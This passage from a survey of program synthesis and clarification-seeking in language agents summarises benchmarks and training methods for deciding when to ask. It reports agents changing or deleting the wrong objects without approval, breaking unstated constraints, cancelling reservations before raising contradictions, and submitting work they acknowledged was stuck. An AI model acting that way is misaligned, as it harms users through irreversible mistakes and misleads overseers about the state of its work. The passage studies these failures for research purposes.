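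Most of these failures happened because the methods compare programs only on a fixed set of inputs. Once the remaining candidates agree on all of those inputs, the method picks one at random, and that program may behave differently on new data. Socrates compares what the programs would do with any input, but it considers loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions.

This thoroughness usually required few extra questions. On the table tasks, Socrates asked an average of 4.4 questions, SampleSy 5.1, and LearnSy 4.2. On the JSON tasks, Socrates asked 5.6, SampleSy 2.6, and LearnSy 3.4, but SampleSy and LearnSy often stopped at the wrong program.

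### How often people answer wrongly

Barnaby and colleagues recruited 18 computer science students to see how people handle the two kinds of question. Each student did three of the four types of task, once with Socrates and once with an earlier method that asked them to supply the correct output.

| Task | Correct answers, multiple choice | Correct answers, supplying the output |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% |
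| JSON | 77.8% | 54.1% |
| Photo editing | 88.2% | 57.9% |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% |

The researchers describe the overall difference as 38% more accurate answers, a relative figure that corresponds to an absolute difference of 24.4 percentage points. Multiple-choice answers took slightly less time on average (48 seconds compared with 56), but the difference in time was statistically significant only for the table tasks.

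These error rates matter because Socrates permanently removes any program that conflicts with an answer. If mistakes are independent, someone who answers four questions gets them all right 61% of the time at 88.5% accuracy per answer, and 17% of the time at 64.1%. So with real users Socrates would probably fall well short of its perfect score, though it should still do better than tools that ask for outputs. A tool could reduce the harm from wrong answers by lowering the probability of conflicting programs instead of removing them, so that later answers could restore the right one.

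The participants' mistakes had several causes. One person counted two messages for an email address instead of three. In a photo task, people overlooked a bicycle that was in the background, out of focus and partly hidden. The software had also failed to detect some of the other bicycles, which made the question harder. Multiple-choice questions don't require participants to work out the output themselves, but a wrong choice doesn't show the reasoning behind it. The researchers therefore analysed only the mistakes in outputs that participants supplied.

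Some apparent mistakes may be differences of intent. In one JSON task, participants had to list each object's name with its ID, but one object had no ID. The reference program listed it with an empty value, while one participant left it out, which the researchers counted as an error. The published part of the task description doesn't mention missing IDs, so the participant may have had a different but reasonable rule in mind. A user working with their own data might want either result.

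### A language model as the prior

FlashFill and Socrates search small languages that experts designed for particular tasks. A general language such as Python can express far more, but nobody can list all the Python programs that fit an example. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) use a language model to suggest candidate programs, and they give a program a higher prior the more likely the model is to write it.

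Their algorithm first has a language model generate 64 test inputs that resemble the user's data. The model then writes 64 candidate programs based on the examples so far. The algorithm runs each program on the test inputs and treats programs with the same outputs on all of them as one behaviour. It asks the user for the correct output on the test input that it expects to be most informative, and removes the programs that gave a different output. When too few programs remain, the model writes new ones that take all the answers into account, and the algorithm reweights them so that they still reflect the original prior. The algorithm stops when one behaviour has a posterior probability above one half.

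Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on the number of questions. Suppose the most expected answer to a question has probability 1/2. Whatever the user answers, the programs that predicted that answer had a combined probability of at most 1/2. Removing the others therefore at least doubles the probability of every program that remains, and the answer provides at least one bit. More generally, if every answer provides at least γ bits, each one multiplies the probability of the intended behaviour by at least 2^γ. If that behaviour starts with a prior of p, which is at most one half, the algorithm stops after no more than

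(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p)) questions, rounded down, plus 1.

With γ = 1 and a prior of one in a thousand, this is 9 questions. With a prior of one in a million, it is 19. If each answer provides half a bit, a prior of one in a thousand takes up to 18 questions. The number of questions is therefore of order (1/γ) log(1/p(f*)), where f* is the intended program, so it grows slowly as the intention becomes more unusual.

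The limit applies to when the algorithm stops and does not ensure that its result is correct. Each answer either rules out a behaviour or leaves it in, so it never changes the relative odds of two behaviours that both survive. If a wrong behaviour has a higher prior than the intended one and fits every answer, the algorithm returns the wrong one.

### Results on hidden Python functions

Chan and Cotterell tested the algorithm on CodeARC, a benchmark that requires a system to infer 1,114 hidden Python functions from inputs and outputs. They compared the algorithm with an agent in which the same language model chose its own questions and stopped when it was confident. Both could see up to 30 examples, including the starting ones, and the agent could also check two of its programs against the hidden function. The table shows the results with one starting example.

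| Model | Accuracy, agent | Accuracy, algorithm | Examples seen, agent | Examples seen, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 13.4% | 16.6% | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 12.9% | 21.2% | 16.6 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8% | 22.9% | 19.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.0% | 33.4% | 11.1 | 10.8 |
| Olmo3-7B | 6.4% | 24.0% | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 23.9% | 17.0% | 16.2 | 13.5 |

The algorithm improved accuracy for every model except Ministral-8B. The largest gain was for Olmo3-7B with ten starting examples, where accuracy rose from 11.3% to 33.2%. The largest saving was 10.5 examples, for Qwen2.5-7B.

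The agents made little use of extra examples. With ten starting examples instead of one, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5-7B agent rose only from 14.8% to 15.6%, while that of the algorithm using the same model rose from 22.9% to 32.2%. One likely reason is that the algorithm runs each program on every example and discards any program that fails. The six models are small and far behind the best current ones, and the largest was the most accurate. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how to use a model's suggestions than about what language models can infer.

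When the algorithm chose the most informative question instead of a random one, it needed about one fewer example per task, but its accuracy usually changed by no more than a few percentage points. Success depended mostly on whether any of the programs the model had written was correct. In 13 to 49% of runs, depending on the model, none of the programs fitted all the answers.

The benchmark's answers were always correct because they came from running the hidden function. A person would have to work out each output, and participants in the Socrates study got that kind of question wrong more than a third of the time. Chan and Cotterell mention users who make mistakes as a possible extension.

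### Stopping at one half

A posterior above one half should mean that the program is more likely right than wrong. With one starting example, the algorithm settled on a wrong program in 34 to 63% of runs. When it settled on a program, that program was right only 28 to 48% of the time, depending on the model. This is partly because a program can match the hidden function on all 64 test inputs and still fail elsewhere. Chan and Cotterell also found that the models' priors were miscalibrated. The behaviour to which a model gave the highest probability was correct far less often than that probability implied. They note that the benchmark's functions may differ from what people would want, so the priors might be more accurate for real requests.

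Even with an accurate prior, one half is an arbitrary threshold for acting, because the right threshold depends on the stakes. In the mug case, the robot would act on its initial 60% guess without asking, although the person's answer was worth 8 points. The rules of Le and colleagues and of Tiwari and colleagues also leave out the value of information, because their thresholds depend only on rankings or uncertainty.

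A tool could set its threshold according to how its output will be used. A threshold of one half may be enough for changes to ten phone numbers that the user can see and undo, but not for changes to a million that will overwrite a customer database. A higher threshold helps only if the tool's probabilities are roughly right. Suppose a language model gives a wrong program 99 times the prior of the right one, both programs fit every answer the user gives, and all other programs have negligible probability. The tool will then give the wrong program a probability of at least 98%.

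## Benchmarks of language agents given incomplete instructions

Several benchmarks test how a language agent, which uses a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, decides whether to ask for clarification. Nearly all of them use incomplete instructions rather than demonstrations. For example, if someone tells an agent to delete the old branch of a software project that has three old branches, the agent has to notice the ambiguity and then decide whether to ask which one to delete. A program synthesiser can detect ambiguity by running its candidate programs and finding an input for which their outputs differ, but a language agent usually has no such list of candidates.

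### Removing part of a complete task

Most of these benchmarks take a task that agents can already do and remove a necessary fact from the instructions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple version in a simulated household. The complete instruction names an object and where to put it, while the incomplete one might be "put a mug somewhere". Because the researchers know which instructions they cut, they can check whether the agent asks about those and carries out the others without asking.

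Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, apply the same design to longer jobs in office software, code repair and the use of online tools:

1. A language model splits an instruction into pieces of information. It estimates how much each piece matters and how easily an agent could guess it.
2. The model deletes one or two pieces, which may concern the goal, a constraint, an input such as a file, or the context.
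3. Agents attempt the shortened task several times. Their results show whether they always fail without the missing piece, sometimes succeed, or reliably work it out.
4. Agents try again with a tool for asking a simulated user. The simulated user has the original instruction and answers only questions about the missing piece.

The benchmark has 285 incomplete tasks. On the 100 that use online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 47% without asking and 78% when it could ask. It had succeeded on all the complete versions. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked, which favours guessing because an agent can guess differently each time. The 100% on complete versions is also slightly inflated, because the researchers kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could all do. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not used in that selection, succeeded on 87% of the complete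 versions.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models than those named in this section, so the exact percentages may be out of date. The comparisons between conditions are still informative.

The effect of an incomplete instruction depends on what is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 48 tasks with five models (GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, and GLM-5.3). They tested each model in four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its input, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the goal was vague or missing, agents completed the task 57 percentage points less often than with full instructions. When a constraint, such as a ban on reading protected files, was vague or missing, they completed the task almost as often as with full instructions, but the share of runs that respected every constraint fell by 73 points.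 An agent has little chance of noticing a rule that nobody has mentioned, even though it can notice that it doesn't know what to produce.

Pu and colleagues observed that a vague phrase such as "the file" can be harder for agents than no phrase at all, because agents may guess its meaning with confidence. Huang and colleagues found the opposite on average: agents failed more often when information was missing than when it was vague. The two findings may be compatible, because agents in AM-Bench got no reply to their questions, and a run in which the agent stopped to ask often counted as unfinished. Huang and colleagues then estimated the effect of a reply by replacing such runs with the same agent's results under full instructions. By this estimate, missing goals did less harm than vague ones, but most of the broken constraints remained.

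### Recognising ambiguity without asking

An agent may fail to ask because it doesn't notice the ambiguity or because it notices and answers anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) separates these two causes using 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of which have more than one reasonable answer. For example, the start date of a television series may differ between the United States and Britain.

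When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most of the ten models identified 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions to answer, the models asked for clarification on at most about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Giving them relevant Wikipedia passages improved their answers but made them even less likely to ask.

Part of this gap may come from how the researchers measured recognition. Most models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and identified only 15 to 27% of the ambiguous questions. Answering directly may also be reasonable, because someone who gets the American date and wanted the British one can ask again. A clarifying question is therefore worth little, as it was when the robot could easily put the mug back. The models are also old (GPT-3.5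 to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5).

### Acting on the wrong target

A wrong guess does more harm when the agent can delete things. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, present UnderspecBench, a benchmark of jobs in running and maintaining software, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. It has 69 families of tasks, each based on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. Within each family, the researchers vary three parts of the instruction:

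- The intent has four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague one.
- The target has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- The potential damage has two levels. The instruction places the task either on a contained system or on a shared one where a mistake would affect other people and be irreversible.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts. The software environment and the correct action stay the same in all 32 versions, so differences in behaviour come from the wording. A program compares the environment before and after each run and records a boundary violation if the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required.

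The abstract reports that 55.8 to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, while the introduction gives the same range for "acted runs", in which the agent did something instead of stopping. The detailed results show that the introduction is right:

| Model and harness | Runs in which it acted | Crossed a boundary, share of all runs | Crossed a boundary, share of acted runs | Asked a question, share of all runs |
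|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

Of all runs, 27.0 to 46.3% crossed a boundary. Counting all runs, rather than only those in which the agent acted, matters most for DeepSeek-v4. It looks as careful as Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code when only runs with action are counted, but it acted much more often and so made many more mistakes. The paper's separate figures for runs that achieved nothing don't fit its other figures. For Haiku in OpenCode, that figure is 69.2%, although the agent acted in 47.7% of runs.

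The agents ran with confirmation disabled, so their commands took effect without a person's approval. A reviewer could have caught some of the mistakes, so the results measure the agents' own judgement and don't predict how often accidents happen in supervised use.

Vague targets did the most harm. In runs where the agent acted, it succeeded safely, doing the right thing and nothing more, 67.9% of the time when the instruction named the target uniquely. With the vaguest targets, it succeeded safely only 8.6% of the time and changed a wrong object 75.1% of the time. Vague intent had a smaller effect, reducing safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. Missing information doesn't explain every violation, since nearly a third of these runs went wrong even with a uniquely named target. Some of those instructions, however, were vague about the action.

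### Why agents ask about targets more than danger

Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but their response to vague intent was less regular. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30%, 34%, 63% and 50% of runs at the four levels. Greater potential damage raised that agent's rate only from 42% to 47%.

Ji and colleagues suggest that when an instruction leaves out its target, the agent can form a specific question. For example, if it sees three old branches, it can ask which one the user means. An instruction that mentions a live system used by customers signals danger, but it doesn't point to a missing fact. This explanation fits the results, though the researchers didn't test it directly.

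An agent should be more willing to ask when a mistake would do more harm, as with the robot throwing things away, even if it is just as sure of its target. Agents that ask only when they see a gap in the instruction consider their uncertainty but ignore how much harm a mistake could do.

The benchmark may understate agents' sensitivity to danger. When the action and the target are both clear, an agent has nothing to ask about at either level of potential damage, so these cases pull the average difference between the levels towards zero. The researchers also changed only the wording, so an agent that inspected the system would find the same environment in both versions.

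A second benchmark, *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested 17 models on tasks in which the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The models were no more careful when a mistake would have had direct effects. They correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that called for changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that called only for a report.

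The harness also affects how often an agent asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex has a dedicated tool for asking. But the extra questions didn't make its actions safer. Safe successes made up 15.5% of all its runs in Codex and 25.3% in OpenCode. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a run that ends with a question can't count as a success.

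### When the answer arrives too late

An agent that asks after an hour of work may already have built the wrong thing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit on the value of an answer at time t:

value at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of actions so far that depend on the missing fact)

For example, a robot that doesn't know whether to clear the table or only put away the mugs may pick up the wrong object first. If it knows to put away the mugs but not which shelf to use, it can collect them before it needs the answer.

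The researchers tested how the timing of a missing fact affects an agent's success, using 84 incomplete tasks from LHAW and over 6,000 runs. They first measured how many actions each model needed with complete instructions. They then supplied the missing fact after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of that number, in a message that read as if the user had just remembered it. The agent couldn't ask questions, so its skill at noticing gaps didn't affect the timing. The table shows the share of cases with at least one success in three attempts, where a case is one task given to one model.

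| Tasks and missing fact | Complete instruction | After 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Online tools, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Code repair, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Code repair, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

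On the tasks with online tools, supplying the goal after 10% of the work raised success from 0.40 to 0.78, almost as high as with the complete instruction. Supplying it after 70% did not help. Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents should check the goal within their first few actions, while a question about a missing input can wait until about halfway.

The evidence for these exact cut-offs is weak. The first row covers only 18 cases, so the drop from 0.78 to 0.50 is a drop from 14 successes to 9. These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark falls at the first or second action. The advice about inputs depends on the difference between 0.36 and 0.33, or about one case in 28.

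The abstract also states that any clarification after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than never asking, but the code-repair results contradict this. Agents given the goal after 90% of the work had a success rate of 0.71, compared with 0.46 for agents that never received it. An agent repairing code can often rewrite what it has done, which may be why late answers still helped. Some of these tasks also took only one action, so all five timings were the same for them. In a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, agents succeeded so rarely that it made no clear difference when they received the goal.

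The researchers then let three models decide when to ask questions, running each for 100 sessions on incomplete tasks from the simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Sonnet 50%, well after the best time to ask about a goal.

Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but every task lacked something, so its 52% rate of asking could also be too low. Pu and colleagues gave the same three models incomplete tasks from the same simulated company and measured rates of 87%, 79% and 32%. The models ranked in the same order, but the rates evidently depend heavily on the selection of tasks and the set-up.

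An agent also can't ask early about a gap it hasn't found yet. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) hides several facts in each task, and the agent discovers that it needs many of them only as it works. Claude Opus 4.6's questions resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore a database, but 11% when it had only the written request.

### Asking too much

A benchmark in which every task lacks something could give full marks to an agent that asks about everything. HiL-Bench counts needless questions as well. Its 300 coding and database tasks each contain three to five gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define quick. A simulated person answers a question if it concerns one of the gaps, and otherwise replies that it is irrelevant. The score, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that concern a gap, with recall, the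 share of gaps that the agent resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80%, a precision of 8%, and an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. The next table gives the results for the database tasks, again counting a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Success with all facts | Success when it has to ask | Gaps resolved | Relevant questions |
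|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The two GPT models mostly asked too few questions. Gemini resolved almost as many gaps as Claude, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. On the coding tasks, no model succeeded more than 9.4% of the time when it had to ask. In 45% of one class of failures, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

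Success rates are low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 14% of the time. Ask-F1 gives partial credit, but it treats every gap and every needless question as equally important, so it can't show whether a question was worth the interruption.

AgentAbstain uses a different safeguard. Each of its 263 pairs contains a task that the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one that it should not. The two differ by one change to the instruction, the tools or the environment. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that chooses at random would get at most 25% of pairs right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and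 59.1% of those they should not. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the second kind.

Many of these pairs test something other than unclear intent, such as a failing tool. On the pairs with an ambiguous action, GLM-5 scored highest, at 53.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 33.3%. When given contradictory instructions for rebooking a flight, seven models cancelled the existing reservation before pointing out the contradiction.

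Asking more questions does not always improve accuracy. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 ambiguous requests, either without advice or with an instruction to ask whenever it detected ambiguity. The numbers of wrong assumptions and turns below are averages per conversation.

| Task | Accuracy, no advice | Accuracy, told to ask | Wrong assumptions, no advice → told to ask | Turns, no advice → told to ask |
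|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (AmbigQA) | 63.5% | 59.8% | 0.81 → 0.28 | 1.90 → 4.20 |
| Database queries (Ambrosia) | 66.2% | 61.7% | 0.89 → 0.34 | 1.84 → 3.33 |
| Charts (nvBench 2.0) | 69.5% | 70.1% | 1.16 → 0.73 | 1.83 → 2.30 |

Telling the model to ask prevented many wrong assumptions but made it less accurate on two of the three benchmarks. On AmbigQA, it also asked an average of 1.83 questions per conversation about matters it had already raised or settled. The experiment favours guessing, however, because the simulated user corrected every wrong assumption and let the model try again. A wrong guess therefore added only a turn to the conversation, whereas in UnderspecBench it can delete a branch that nobody restores.

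Dutta and colleagues got better results with a more specific prompt, using mistakes from earlier conversations to write advice on when to ask and when to assume. On AmbigQA, this advice raised the share of conversations with no wrong assumptions, repeated questions or irrelevant questions from 31.8% to 39.5%, and accuracy was 64.7%. Training can also change how agents ask questions.

Agents also ask fewer questions when told that the user is busy. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was working on other things but available, or that the user was very busy and it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 runs, the second message cut the number of questions by about half, from 241 to 124. The gain from asking, measured by progress on the task, fell by less than a third, from 23.8 to 16.7 points.

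### Simulated people and known answers

In most of these experiments, the simulated user replies at once, knows the answer and gives it correctly. HiL-Bench includes a gap in the instructions only if it has a single unambiguous answer that the agent can't find or guess. Each task must also be nearly impossible without the missing facts, and at least one model must be able to solve it with them. These checks ensure that failing to ask affects whether the agent succeeds. They also exclude the cases where asking is least useful, such as when a person hasn't decided what they want or doesn't understand the question.

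Another limitation of removing information from a finished instruction is that researchers can delete only what someone thought to write down. Real users may leave out things that seem too obvious to mention, or that they don't know the agent needs. These benchmarks also don't show how often ordinary requests lack important information. An agent tuned on mostly incomplete tasks could ask too many questions in a job where most instructions are clear.

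In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in 165 airline and shop tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people and gave more of the necessary information at the start. They also expressed less uncertainty and were less likely to object when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated customers. On a scale of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users.

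The participants were following a script, so even this comparison may understate the gap. A person booking their own flight might change their mind, lose patience or not know the answer. Tang and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in their planning study, where people often left out the fact that would have corrected a wrong plan.

The bias can also go the other way. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on the hardest ones. Changing the model that simulated the user shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, which is as large as some of the differences between agents in these benchmarks.

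Restricting what a simulated user can say makes results depend less on which model plays the user. When Dutta and colleagues used an ordinary simulated user, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 63% with GPT-5 as the user and 45% with a smaller model, Phi-4. When the simulated user could reveal only a fixed list of preferences, accuracy was 62% with either model. This makes comparisons between agents fairer, but they don't claim that it makes the simulated user more like a person.

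### Learning a goal from someone's plan

A demonstration can look complete even when it leaves the goal ambiguous. The nearest equivalent in these benchmarks is probably the missing constraint in AM-Bench, where agents finished the task without realising that a rule applied. This suggests that agents would rarely ask questions after watching a demonstration, but the benchmarks don't test that.

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, come closer to testing whether language models can infer intent from a single demonstration. They gave the models some of a person's goals and the sequence of actions the person expected a robot to take. In each of 500 problems about stacking blocks, delivering packages and similar tasks, the models had to infer the remaining goals from that plan. The person also had mistaken beliefs about the starting situation, so some actions in the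 plan might be impossible.

None of the models asked a question unprompted, but the prompt told them to name the goals, which gave them little reason to ask. The researchers then had the models write questions, which another language model answered in the person's place. With the answers, Gemma-4-26B named exactly the right goals on 42% of block-stacking problems, up from 13%. Qwen3.5-27B got worse on planetary rover problems, falling from 52% to 37%. After receiving answers, it more often added goals that the person didn't have.

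The simulated person may have contributed to both results. It sometimes listed the goals outright, which left the model nothing to infer, and sometimes gave false or misleading information. The models are also much smaller than the leading ones.

Researchers could test demonstrations more directly with matched pairs like those in AgentAbstain. In one recording, a person would move a red mug to a shelf and leave a red book on the table. In the other, the person would move the same mug with nothing else on the table. The agent would then be given a blue mug and a red book. It should shelve the mug without asking if it saw the first recording, but ask if it saw the second, unless a mistake would be easy to undo.

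## Training experiments that teach language models when to ask

Dutta and colleagues found that telling a model to ask more questions can make it less accurate. Several groups have instead changed models' rewards during training. Their experiments use incomplete requests rather than demonstrations, and mostly small models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Why training favours a confident answer

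Developers often train language models on people's rankings of possible replies to a conversation. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that this discourages questions, because the people ranking the replies never see what the model would do with an answer. A complete reply that assumes one meaning can look more useful than a question.

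Rewarding correct answers also discourages asking if each training exercise ends after the model's first reply. In the mug case, the robot's best guess is right 60% of the time. If a right action earns 1 point and the exercise ends after the robot's first move, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and asking earns 0. If the exercise continues until the robot has heard the answer and acted on it, asking earns 1 point.

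Zhang and colleagues extend the exercise by simulating users who mean different things by the same request. Each user answers the model's question, and the model then replies to that user. A question ranks above a direct answer if it leads to the right reply for more of these users, and a tie goes to the direct answer. This method improved the match between the model's answers and the ones users wanted by 4 to 5% compared with ranking single replies.

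A reward for the final answer still doesn't show which question helped, and a model that never asks can't discover that asking pays.

### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, address both problems with a training method called CIGAsk. They mainly tested it on PACIFIC, a set of questions about company accounts, of which about 16% are ambiguous. For example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. GPT-4o plays the user and knows which year the user means. Training repeats four steps:

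1. The model attempts a request five times. In each attempt, it can ask up to three questions before answering.
2. After each question, a frozen copy of the starting model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The question earns a reward if the reply raised that probability.
3. At the end of the attempt, the model earns up to 1 point for its answer, and a bonus or penalty for its decision to ask or not.
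4. The training algorithm makes the choices in the better attempts more likely.

The reward for a question is:

question reward = 0.3 × [ln P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − ln P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)]

Li and colleagues limit the difference in brackets to between −0.5 and 2. The bonus for the decision depends on whether the dataset labels the request ambiguous:

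| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Suppose the user means 2019, and the frozen model gives the 2019 figure a probability of 0.2 without a reply and 0.8 with a reply naming the year. These probabilities are illustrative. A question about the year then earns 0.3 × ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 0.42.

| Attempt | Question reward | Bonus | Answer | Total |
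|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which year, then answers correctly | 0.42 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.72 |
| Asks for "more context", learns nothing, answers wrongly | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Guesses the right year | 0 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Guesses the wrong year | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

The totals are only a rough guide, because the algorithm rescales the question rewards and the final rewards separately before combining them. It also compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same request. Before rescaling, asking scores 0.6 more than not asking when the request is ambiguous and 0.3 less when it is clear, so a missed question loses twice as much reward as a needless one.

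The next table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,952 requests. The answer score runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to ask first every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Training on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
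| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| CIGAsk without the bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| CIGAsk without the question reward | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk without either | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

When the prompt let the model choose whether to ask, it asked more often about clear requests than ambiguous ones. The bonus mainly helped the model learn when to ask, while the question reward mainly improved its questions, raising the answer score from 0.700 to 0.768 in conversations where it asked. When the model being trained replaced the frozen copy in step 2, the overall answer score fell to 0.607, probably because the standard for a good question shifted as the model changed.

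Even so, the trained model asked many needless questions. If 16% of the test requests were ambiguous, about 61% of the requests it asked about were clear. Gemma-2-9B, a different model given the same training, did much better in this respect, asking questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones. Li and colleagues ran each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

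### Comparing a question with carrying on

The reply to a question can make the correct answer more likely even if the model would have succeeded without it. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore measure what a question adds by running the model with and without it. They typically start five runs from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal. The model continues as usual in two runs and first asks one of two chosen questions in the other three.

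value of a question = average score after asking − average score after carrying on

This is the value of information to the actual model rather than to a perfect decision-maker, so an answer the model ignores has no value.

A small predictor learns to estimate this value from the conversation. The model then asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero. The researchers keep updating the predictor during training because asking becomes more valuable as the model gets better at using answers, and less valuable as it gets better at working alone. When they stopped updating the predictor, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points, depending on the task.

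One of their tests, IN3, mixes vague instructions with complete ones. After training, Qwen3-4B correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of cases, compared with 65.74% before training and 77.47% for the best alternative method. The trained model asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions.

Two models can have the same vague-ask rate and still differ in judgement, because the rate leaves out the complete instructions. Suppose a test has 70 vague instructions and 30 complete ones, and two models each ask for clarification on 60 of the vague ones. If one also asks on 3 of the complete instructions and the other on 20, their judgement accuracies are 87% and 70%. The figures for CLEAT imply that it asked needlessly on more than 16% of the complete instructions, since its overall accuracy was lower than its accuracy on the vague ones.

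Neither measure shows whether the questions were good. Huang and colleagues also measured the share of the missing details that the model obtained, weighted by importance. Training raised this share from 54.3% to 67.6%.

### Rewarding progress towards the user's goal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a separate model, called a clarifier, to help an existing agent. They use a version of τ-Bench, a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline, in which customers make vague requests. After the agent uses a tool, such as an order search, the clarifier decides whether to ask the customer something. Its reward depends on how much the exchange helps it predict a written description of the customer's goal:

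reward = [ln P(goal | conversation with the question and reply) − ln P(goal | conversation before the question)] / length of the goal

The clarifier gets a reward of 0 if it doesn't ask a question and a negative reward if its question makes the goal harder to predict. The simulated customer gives details only in response to specific questions. If the customer volunteered more, the clarifier could be rewarded for asking vague questions.

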